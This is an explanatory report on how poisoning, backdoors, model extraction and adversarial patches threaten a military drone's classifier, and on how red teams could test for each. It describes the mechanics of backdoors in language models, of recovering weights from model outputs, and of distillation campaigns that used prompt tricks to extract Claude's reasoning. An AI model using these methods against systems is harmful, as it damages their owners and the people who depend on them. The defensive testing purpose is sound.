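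The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, also lists targeted poisoning, which makes a model worse at one category without any trigger. For example, a drone's classifier might become poor at recognising one type of tank. Testers could miss this if they looked only at the average score across all vehicles, but would probably see it if they scored each type separately.

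*AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, the FBI and other American and allied cyber agencies, advises operators to suspect an attack when a model's performance changes abruptly. This is reasonable for cruder attacks, but a backdoor doesn't change the model's performance until an input contains the trigger.

### How much poison does a backdoor take?

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. For a large language model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed to require an attacker with considerable resources.

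*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

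The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. A bigger dataset therefore gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned documents without requiring many more of them.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular job. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

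But gibberish is simple to teach, and the team did not check whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The poisoned models were also language models, so 250 pictures may not be enough to poison a tank classifier.

In November, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reported that clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on data that included 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and labelled as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The classifier mistook new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch for 7s only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of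 the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the classifier still almost never made the mistake.

This is probably because the first classifier's training data did not show whether the digits or the patch was the reason the poisoned pictures were labeled 7. Clean pictures of the same digits rule out the digits, leaving the patch as the reason.

In the team's language-model experiments, the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison, and it still required a minimum amount of poison. But a programme usually wants more data of the same kind. If it checks a supplier's pictures by training a model on that batch alone, it may find nothing wrong, then activate the backdoor when it mixes the batch with its own clean pictures.

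The two studies also weaken the case for NSA's suggestion to add clean data so that the model "forgets" the poison when there are few poisoned examples. This may work against attacks on overall accuracy, but attacks with only 250 poisoned documents succeeded even when the training data contained billions of words.

### Image classifiers and object detectors

A drone that searches for vehicles usually needs an object detector, which has to find each object in a picture as well as label it. *DETOUR* (2026) says this extra complexity is why backdoors in detectors have been studied less. But these backdoors can have more varied effects. According to *BadDet+* (2026), researchers have made detectors report objects that weren't there, mislabel real ones and ignore others. Making a detector ignore objects would probably be the most useful of these to an army hiding its tanks.

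The trigger also has to work in the physical world. In many experiments, researchers edit it into the image digitally, which an attacker usually can't do to a drone's view. *CIS-BA* (2025) notes that this makes the attacks less effective in real use, and *BadDet+* cites evidence that backdoors trained with artificial triggers transfer poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. Other researchers have used real objects as triggers, including a T-shirt and a basketball. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes an experiment in which a poisoned model mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a 100 km/h speed limit sign.

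Physical triggers make poisoning harder. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) points out that photographing real trigger objects beside the things a classifier must recognise takes a lot of time and labour. For the drone, an attacker would need overhead pictures of tanks with the trigger on them, in different weather and light. A foreign army could take these with modest effort because it has its own tanks and drones. An amateur would have to rely on public or artificial images, with less chance of success.

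### Getting the poison into the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described how an attacker could change training data, an ability that hundreds of earlier papers had simply assumed. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and some of the domain names in those addresses expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain controls what later users of the list download from it. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted integrity checks that let users detect changed files, so that price is now mainly of historical interest.

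Placing the poison is usually what separates a weak attacker from a strong one. No Pentagon document rates these routes, but GAO's definitions of the four levels suggest roughly the following:

| Where the poison enters | Threat level needed to place it | Access posture | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Limited | Outsider | Knowing which data the programme will use |
| Contractor's labelling chain | Nascent for a labeller acting alone, moderate for a hacker | Insider at the contractor, or outsider | Getting the job or breaking into the network |
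| Shared pretrained model | Moderate for the attacker's own model, advanced for a trusted supplier's | Outsider to the programme, insider at the supplier | Getting the programme to use the model |
| Classified dataset | Advanced from outside, possibly nascent for a cleared employee | Outsider who gains access, or insider | Reaching an isolated, monitored network |

**Public web data.** Carlini and colleagues assumed a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary" with no inside knowledge. NSA's guidance calls this kind of poisoning "a viable threat from low-resource threat actors", which is about as close as a US security agency has come to assigning it an attacker level. The limited level seems a better fit than nascent, because the attacker must still design examples that teach the model something useful to the attacker.

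Poisoning the web is much easier than poisoning a particular weapon through it. The attacker has to guess which collection a contractor will download, perhaps years ahead, and hope that the contractor's engineers don't filter out the poison. Finding out for certain might require spying on the contractor, which would put the operation at the moderate level or above.

Evidence of real poisoning attacks is limited. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of none against web-scale datasets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre now says that adversaries are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it doesn't name them.

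A dishonest labeller in a contractor's labelling chain can easily mislabel pictures, but a backdoor also needs a trigger in the pictures, which the labeller may not be able to add. However, Wenger and colleagues proposed that existing image collections already contain objects that could serve as triggers if somebody changed the labels.

Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible way into fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have done less work on how practical this is. The level of attacker needed probably depends most on how the contractor checks its labels. If two people label each picture independently, one dishonest labeller will produce many disagreements. An attacker would then have to change the labels after the check, most likely by breaking into the server that stores them. That would take a moderate attacker with customised malware, or an administrator.

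If a programme starts from a shared pretrained model that already contains a backdoor, protecting the programme's own data will not keep the backdoor out, and further training may not remove it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested this on robots whose models turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The attacker planted the backdoor before the model was released and had no access to the buyers' data. After the buyers fine-tuned the model on clean data, the backdoor still worked in 79.8% of attempts on real-world tasks, compared with 36.6% for an earlier method. In simulation its success rates were above 90%, and the model's performance on normal tasks hardly changed.

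How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning varies with the attack and the model. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor in a language model worked only about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor before fine-tuning, so its accuracy would have given a buyer no reason to suspect it.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in an image model that stays dormant until the buyer fine-tunes the model, so testing the downloaded file would not reveal the backdoor. An attacker may not need to poison any data. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) considers a supplier who tampers with the program that defines how the model calculates its answers.

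Designing a backdoor that survives fine-tuning takes expertise comparable to writing custom malware, which suggests a moderate attacker. Anyone can then upload the model to a public site. Altering the files of a supplier that defence contractors trust is much harder, and probably requires an advanced attacker or one of the supplier's own staff. The Defense Science Board's 2013 scale would put both attackers in its top two tiers because they create a flaw instead of finding one, even though a small research group could design such a backdoor.

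No public experiment has measured how hard it is to poison a classified dataset. The advanced rating is based on how hard it usually is to reach a high-value, isolated network and change files there unnoticed. A cleared employee with permission to edit the data could avoid both difficulties.

Attackers can also poison training data without network access. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned in a study of Air Force AI that camouflage and deception can poison both the data and its labels. Even if a collection of enemy tank pictures is classified, the enemy controls what the pictures show. If its army painted the same mark on every decoy it left in view, a model trained on those pictures might learn to associate the mark with decoys, even though every label was correct. The army could later paint the mark on real tanks. This takes vehicles, planning and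 patience but no hacking, so the four levels describe it badly. The enemy also couldn't be sure that the trick had worked.

### Testing for an attack that has already happened

DoD Manual 5000.101 calls for tests of data poisoning, but a red team that first gets access to the drone after training has ended cannot poison its training data. A real attacker would have done so months or years earlier, at a company that may not be part of the test.

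The manual's ordinary protection is an independent test dataset that testers never share with the developers. This defends well against poison that lowers accuracy, as long as nobody has tampered with the test set too, which the manual also counts as data poisoning. The test set won't reveal a backdoor unless some of its pictures happen to contain the trigger.

One substitute is to train a deliberately poisoned copy of the model. Suppose testers make two copies of the drone's classifier, one from the real training data and one from the same data plus poison. They show both copies 100 tanks, first without a yellow square on the roof and then with one:

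| Copy of the classifier | Tanks recognised without the square | Tanks recognised with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95 | 94 |
| Poisoned | 94 | 20 |

An ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor, since the two copies' results differ by only one tank when the square is absent. Testers can then let a unit use the poisoned copy on a mission and see whether anybody notices the missing tanks. This exercise would probably provide the best available evidence of how much harm poisoning would do.

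Testing a deliberately poisoned copy of the model provides no evidence that an attacker could have inserted the poison, or that the real model is clean. The testers choose the trigger, and a real attacker might choose a better one. Testers need to train on the full mixture of data, because Clarke and colleagues found that the same poison can be harmless alone but effective when mixed with other data. They also need to train more than one poisoned copy, because repeated training on the same data can produce different models, according to the manual.

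Testers can also search the real model for backdoors. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, worked on such methods for several years and produced sets of test models that other researchers now use. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that detecting and removing backdoors is still difficult and that every stage of the supply chain needs its own defences. A search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the model is clean.

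A supply-chain review examines who could have poisoned the data. Reviewers check where the pictures and the pretrained model came from, who could edit them, and whether anyone verified the labels. Manual 5000.101 helps by requiring data cards, short documents on how developers collected, processed and secured each dataset. NSA also recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data.

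The word "known" limits the value of such a certificate. Digital fingerprints of files have a similar weakness. As the Australian Cyber Security Centre explains, they show that a file matches what the source published, but not that the source was clean. A review can show that a moderate attacker had an easy way in, but not what the drone would have done afterwards.

With the contractor's permission, a red team could make the review more realistic by trying to slip harmless marked pictures into the labelling queue. If the pictures reached the training set, testers would know what access and skill it took to put them there. Testing a poisoned copy of the model as well would show the effect of poisoning. The red team would have to make the attempt during development, long before the adversarial assessment, and testers would learn little from it about a public model that somebody else had trained.

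The cheapest substitute is a white card. Controllers could alter the drone's output so that certain tanks disappear from the operators' screens, without telling the operators why, since a real backdoor would give no warning. This shows whether the unit cross-checks the drone against other sensors and how it copes once it stops trusting the classifier. But the controllers have to invent the fault, and they may make it more obvious or reliable than a real backdoor.

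## What level of attacker can copy a model?

If a model answers queries from the public, a limited attacker can build a working imitation of it. Reading the weights out of well-protected military hardware probably takes an advanced attacker. A drone's classifier is a mixed case. It normally doesn't answer queries from outsiders, but every drone carries the whole model, and some drones come down in enemy territory.

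An attacker can copy a model by training an imitation on its answers, calculating some of its weights from its outputs, or stealing the weights file from a contractor's server or a captured drone. The first two methods are kinds of model extraction.

### Training an imitation

To imitate an image classifier, an attacker collects pictures, submits them, records the answers and trains a new model to give the same ones. The attacker learns more if the classifier returns a score for every category, such as 70% tank and 25% lorry, than if it returns only the word "tank". *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments with both kinds of answer. The imitations still learned useful behaviour when queries were restricted and the attacker's pictures differed from the original training data.

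The attacker may not need any pictures, because some methods generate their own. These methods usually start with random noise, and a classifier's answers to noise are so uninformative that the attacker wastes thousands of queries. The method in *DiMEx* (2026) avoids this by using an image generator, and it typically uses fewer than 100,000 queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes similar attacks on object detectors, so a drone that locates vehicles as well as labelling them could also be attacked.

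*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a copy's accuracy from its fidelity. An accurate copy does the job about as well as the original, while a faithful one gives the same answer as the original to every input, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a drone's classifier and an imitation each get 90 pictures out of 100 right, but make their mistakes on different pictures. They are equally accurate but agree on only 80 pictures. An attacker who just wants a classifier could use the imitation, but couldn't rely on it to learn which tanks the drone will miss.

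The largest known imitation campaigns have targeted language models. The technique is called distillation, and it is legitimate when a company trains a small model on the answers of its own larger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By June it had told US senators that Alibaba alone had held nearly 29 million since April, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The September figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are much higher:

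| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The companies generally reached Claude through resellers that opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before answering, then trained its own Qwen models on the saved text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then ran a larger campaign with the tricks that worked. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, blocks requests that look like distillation, and can demand proof of identity.

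Anthropic can count exchanges on its own service, but it had to infer who was behind them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. He objects more to calling distillation theft than to Anthropic's counts. The NSA, CISA and FBI support the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, including Alibaba, and says that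 the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

These campaigns are hard to place on the four threat levels. None of the companies needed to break into Anthropic's network, and anyone can buy access from a reseller, which suggests a limited attacker. But sustaining nearly 3 million exchanges a day takes the money and organisation of a large company. Imitating a vehicle classifier is a far smaller job. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made 100,000 exchanges in less than an hour. If a classifier were open to the public, a limited attacker could probably afford to imitate it.

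### Calculating weights from outputs

An imitation has its own weights, which differ from the original's. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could also recover some of the real weights of a commercial language model.

A language model's last step turns a list of internal numbers into a score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The list might have 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary 32,000 entries. The last layer of weights, a large table called W, does the conversion:

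scores = W × internal numbers

The scores cannot all vary independently, because so many of them come from so few numbers. A tiny model might have two internal numbers, a and b, and three words whose scores are a, b and a + b. Someone who saw only the scores would soon notice that the third is always the sum of the first two, and would conclude that only two numbers feed the last layer. Against a real model, the attacker collects more sets of scores than there are internal numbers, then uses standard linear algebra to find the independent patterns among them. The number of patterns is the width of the layer, and the patterns themselves give W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

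Commercial services did not show users all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the five most likely words and let users boost words of their choice. The team boosted four words at a time into the top five, compared them with a fixed reference word, and corrected for the boost. They repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Finding the layer's width | Copying the whole layer |
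|---|---|---|
| ada | Under 2 million queries, $1 | Under 20 million queries, $4 |
| babbage | Under 4 million queries, $2 | Under 40 million queries, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Under 40 million queries, $200 | Under 400 million queries, $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Under 40 million queries, $800 | Under 400 million queries, $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths. The team did not copy the GPT-3.5 layers, to keep those weights secure. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, so the prices are out of date. Carlini and colleagues also saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer.

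Inventing this attack took specialists, but a limited attacker who knew some mathematics could have repeated the published method for $12. The attack would probably fail against a drone, because it works only when a model has more outputs than internal numbers. A classifier with ten categories of vehicle might turn several hundred internal numbers into ten scores, and an attacker can't tell from ten scores how many internal numbers there are. Older methods can recover an entire network, but only if it is small and of a simple type.

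### RAND's scale for weight theft

The closest existing attempt to rank attackers of AI comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND sorted operations to steal weights into five categories of "operational capacity", or OC. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation:

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
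| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist's attempt |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | An opportunistic attack by a professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | A criminal syndicate's attack, or theft by an insider |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | A standard operation by a leading state-sponsored group |
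| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A top priority of the most capable states |

OC1 roughly matches the Pentagon's nascent level, OC2 its limited level, and OC3 its moderate level. OC4 and OC5 would both count as advanced, though the Joint Staff's five tiers divide the strongest attackers in a similar way to OC4 and OC5.

RAND's scale has two advantages over the Pentagon's. First, it ranks operations instead of attackers. A foreign intelligence service capable of OC5 operations will mount them against very few targets, and most of its victims will face OC4 or less. Second, it puts numbers on resources, as the Homeland Security scale does for hardware, so a planner can compare a red team with RAND's attackers. Ten people working for two weeks provide 20 person-weeks. RAND's OC3 team, with ten people for at least three months, has about 130, and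 its OC4 team has more than 5,000. By this measure, an ordinary operational test falls short of even a moderate attacker, although the help that red teams get from the programme makes up for some of the difference.

The scale's main weakness is how it treats insiders. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in OC3 along with a ten-person criminal gang because it judges that robust defence against either takes a similar investment. This helps a company decide what to spend, but it mixes access with capability.

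RAND also asked experts how likely an operation in each category would be to succeed with each of 38 methods. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. Some of the scores that matter most for a weapon's model are:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
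| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Defeating physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with ordinary security, plus whatever specific defence the method has to overcome. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker does not obtain them. RAND warned that extraction and distillation could change very rapidly. The campaigns of 2026 suggest that the distillation scores now underestimate attackers' ability to make a useful imitation, although an imitation does not include the original model's weights.

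RAND has not revised the five categories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the 2024 definitions and applies them to the theft of techniques and know-how. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for buildings that could protect a model from the most advanced states, with features such as one-way data links. A drone can't have that kind of protection because it has to carry the model towards the enemy.

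### A model inside a weapon

An enemy on the ground can learn a little about a drone's classifier by putting out decoys and watching which ones the drone follows. A hundred decoys would give about a hundred data points, far too few to train a good imitation.

Attackers who capture a working drone could query its model by showing its camera pictures on a screen and recording the labels. At one picture a second, 100,000 queries would take about 28 hours. They would need to see the labels, though, and the drone might send them only over an encrypted link. The pictures would also have to look realistic to the camera.

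Reading the weights directly gives a perfect copy and works even if the drone can no longer fly. If the storage chip holds the weights unencrypted, someone with ordinary electronics skills can probably copy the file. If the file is encrypted, a drone that can start up and recognise vehicles without help must have the key on board. The attacker could try to extract the key from a protected chip, infer it from the chip's power use or emissions (a side-channel attack), or read the decrypted weights from memory while the drone is running.

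RAND's experts gave side-channel attacks the same scores as defeating hardware security. Even an OC5 operation has only about a 50% chance of succeeding, and anything below OC4 has at most a 20% chance. Copying a model from a well-protected drone would therefore take an advanced attacker. However, the scores are for companies' systems, and an army that has captured a drone has advantages over someone breaking into a company. It can take as long as it likes, and if several drones crash, it can ruin a few in the attempt. But military hardware may be better protected than a company's, so the scores could be too high or too low for drones.

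Designers can make the wreck less useful. If the crew loads the decryption key before each flight and the drone keeps it only in memory that clears when the power fails, a drone with a dead battery contains only an encrypted file. This would not help if the drone landed intact and still running.

A militia with no technical skill could pick up a wrecked drone and sell it to a foreign intelligence service that is able to copy the model. Testers may therefore have to plan for an advanced attacker in the laboratory even if they expect only a moderate one on the battlefield.

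An attacker can also target the companies that make the drone instead of the drone itself. Anthropic describes a group, apparently the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, that stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system in 2026. The group spent several days working out the system's architecture, parts and suppliers, and also copied the mailboxes of at least two component manufacturers. A development kit is not a trained model, but a group that can steal one from a company's network might well be able to steal the other. Midnight Blizzard is also called APT-29, which the Joint Staff uses as an example of its "extreme" tier.

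GAO's definitions and RAND's scores together suggest these levels for the drone's classifier:

| Route to a copy | Threat level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a drone in flight | Impractical at any level | It gives outsiders almost no answers |
| Querying a captured drone that works | Limited if the labels are visible, otherwise moderate or above | The method is public, but reaching the labels may take custom tools |
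| Reading unprotected weights from a wreck | Limited | Ordinary electronics skills and equipment |
| Reading weights behind hardware protection | Advanced | Low odds even for state-sponsored groups |
| Hacking a contractor | Moderate, or advanced if the network is isolated and monitored | Customised malware, or a long operation |
| Copying the file as an employee | Nascent | Authorised access takes the place of skill |

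The three access postures do not cover capture well. An attacker who has captured a drone has no account on it, so "nearsider" is the closest term, but a nearsider in a normal test can't cut the system open. A test plan should state separately whether the attacker has a captured unit and whether it still works.

### What is a copy worth?

A copied language model is valuable mainly for what it can do. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation gives Chinese companies much shorter development times and lower costs. A state with its own drones can probably train its own vehicle classifier, so it gains more from learning how the copied one fails. With a faithful copy, it can find out in private which vehicles, angles and weather conditions the target drone handles badly, and craft deceptive inputs.

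The weights may also reveal something about the training pictures, such as which of the enemy's vehicles the Americans had photographed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can also reveal some of the developers' techniques. Every drone of the same type probably carries the same weights, so one wreck can expose the whole fleet. Extracting the weights may take an advanced attacker, but the file is easy to pass on, and a much weaker attacker could then run it on an ordinary computer.

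An adversarial assessment can easily miss the harm from a stolen model because it focuses on the mission in progress. If a red team copies the weights on the third day, the drone still labels tanks correctly and the unit finishes its mission, so the data collectors have no damage to rate. The consequences might come a year later, for a different unit. Testers should therefore report the theft of a model as a separate result, along with the access, tools and time it took.

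Capture needs a separate test because a red team working over a network doesn't dismantle hardware. The programme could give hardware specialists a drone, or just its computer, and see how far they get in a fixed number of weeks. Reading a chip may destroy it, so this test should take place in a laboratory rather than during the field test.

Testers could also measure how long the programme takes to train a replacement model and install it on every drone. A stolen copy is less useful to an attacker once the fleet stops using that model, although a replacement trained on the same pictures may have many of the same weaknesses.

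## What level of attacker can make a model misread its inputs?

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes what reaches the model and leaves the model itself alone. A nascent attacker can try this by downloading a published deceptive pattern, printing it and laying it on a vehicle, but the pattern will probably fail against any model except the one its designers tuned it on. Designing a new pattern on a substitute model and making it work outdoors takes an attacker at roughly the moderate level. Tuning a pattern on a weapon's own model and checking it through the weapon's own sensor normally takes an advanced attacker, mainly because the model and the sensor are hard to get.

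### A small change and a large error

Researchers usually write the attacker's problem like this:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds δ, a list of changes to the pixels. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, commonly measured as the biggest change to any single pixel, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. The trained model is f, so f(x + δ) is its output for the altered picture. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label.

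A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, shows how a small change can do so much. Suppose a score above zero means "tank" and a score below zero means "lorry", and a tiny picture of a tank has four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1:

| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Change | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
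| 2 | −3 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |

The original score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the model classifies the picture as "tank". With ε = 0.1, the attacker darkens the pixels that have positive weights and brightens the others. The score becomes 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the classification changes to "lorry". A common loss for a picture of a tank is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which rises from 0.51 to 0.91.

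The attack works because all four changes move the score in the same direction. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 would lower the score only to 0.2, because the effects partly cancel. A real picture has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a wrong answer.

A painter can't adjust every pixel that a drone's camera records. For a printed patch, the attacker limits the area instead and may change everything inside it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, design such a patch by minimising this sum:

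highest vehicle confidence + 0.01 × unprintable colours + 2.5 × roughness

The first term is the detector's confidence that it sees a vehicle. The second penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the third, the smoothness term, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In one set of simulations, a patch designed without the smoothness term cut the detector's confidence by 33%, and one designed with a multiplier of 1 on that term cut it by 81%. With a multiplier of 40, the patch was almost a single colour and cut confidence by 47%.

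### Searching with and without the model

A white-box attacker can calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would raise the loss. In the linear example, the attacker can read this directly from the weights. In a neural network it depends on the picture, so the attacker changes the pixels slightly, recalculates and repeats.

A black-box attacker who can see the scores can estimate the same thing by experiment. Raising pixel 1 by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, so that pixel's weight is 2. Four extra queries are enough to work out the whole toy classifier. Doing this for a full-sized picture would take hundreds of thousands of queries for each step, so practical methods change many pixels at once and keep the changes that help.

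Outsiders can't see the model's scores on a drone in flight, so an attacker may develop the attack on a substitute, a different model trained for a similar job, and hope it also fools the target. Researchers call this transfer. Transfer requires no queries to the target and no copy of it, but an attacker who has a copy can skip the substitute and run a white-box search.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, measured how much inside knowledge is worth. Their target was a simple network that labelled 73% of small photographs correctly. They attacked it five times, knowing less each time:

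| What the attacker knows | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, design and training data | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy barely protected this model. But the attacker changed pixels digitally, which on a drone requires access to its data feed, and someone with that access has easier ways to cause trouble. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) makes the more general point that, for an attacker with network access, ordinary hacking of the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematically crafted input.

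### Traffic signs and tracking drones

Most early work on physical attacks involved everyday objects. One team 3D-printed a patterned turtle that a model classified as a rifle. DARPA (2019) announced a research programme on such attacks and cited an altered stop sign that a model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial car system whose model the researchers could not inspect.

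Later tests on several cars gave much weaker results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for a February 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published methods of hiding signs and tried them on four popular cars. They tuned the patterns on two substitute models and tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute, three times each. The pattern failed every time in 28 combinations, and in the other two it hid a stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer.

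The two successes used different methods and different substitutes, so an attacker could hardly have predicted them. But anyone who could rent that car and try a few patterns would have found them. Testing on the real product may help an attacker as much as knowing how its model works.

The attacks failed partly because three of the four cars kept signs in memory after detecting them. A car that detected a sign for one second still responded to it a minute later, after the researchers had hidden it. A hiding pattern therefore has to work along the whole approach. A pattern that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second has an average success rate of 50%, but the car still detects the sign every time.

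Wang and colleagues estimated the effect by multiplying the success rates along the approach. These are their white-box results for a stop sign:

| Method | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 7% |
| SIB (2019) | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 45% |
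| FTE (2022) | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 48% | 5% |

Making a false sign appear is easier than hiding a real one, because a system that remembers its detections only has to be fooled once. With memory taken into account, SIB's attempts to create false signs succeeded 88% of the time with full knowledge of the model and 64% by transfer, compared with 45% and 12% for its attempts to hide signs. If a weapon keeps a record of every vehicle it has detected, an enemy may likewise find it easier to create false targets than to hide real ones.

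*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack on drones, which uses an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes a drone following a person underestimate how large that person looks. The drone then flies closer, as it would if the person were moving away. In white-box tests, an experimenter carried the drone by hand, starting 6 to 12 metres away, and moved it as its software would have. The most developed version of the attack brought the camera to within half a metre in every run, against both models it was tried on. Xie and colleagues also report a 100% success rate at bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but this is less impressive because some runs started closer than that.

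The umbrella patterns worked poorly on models they weren't designed for. On a score that averages success over several degrees of shrinkage, the most developed patterns averaged 54% on the models they were designed for and 4% on others. A simpler design that resembled a standing person did better on other models, at 13%. Even so, the team got three commercial drones to crash or fly close enough to be captured, without access to their models. The team had bought the drones, but an attacker can't normally buy a military system.

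### Vehicles seen from above

The evidence on overhead cameras is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tuned patches on the actual detection models, then used a drone to film a Jeep with the patches from heights of up to 400 feet. The patches cut detection almost to zero in digital tests, but in the desert they stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

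Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from a distant aircraft might take a pattern the size of a football field, which rules out hiding moving vehicles. They also calculated that in video at 30 frames a second, a pattern that works on 99% of frames would still let the model identify the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that failures are spread evenly. If they all happened when the drone was directly overhead, the vehicle might stay hidden for much longer.

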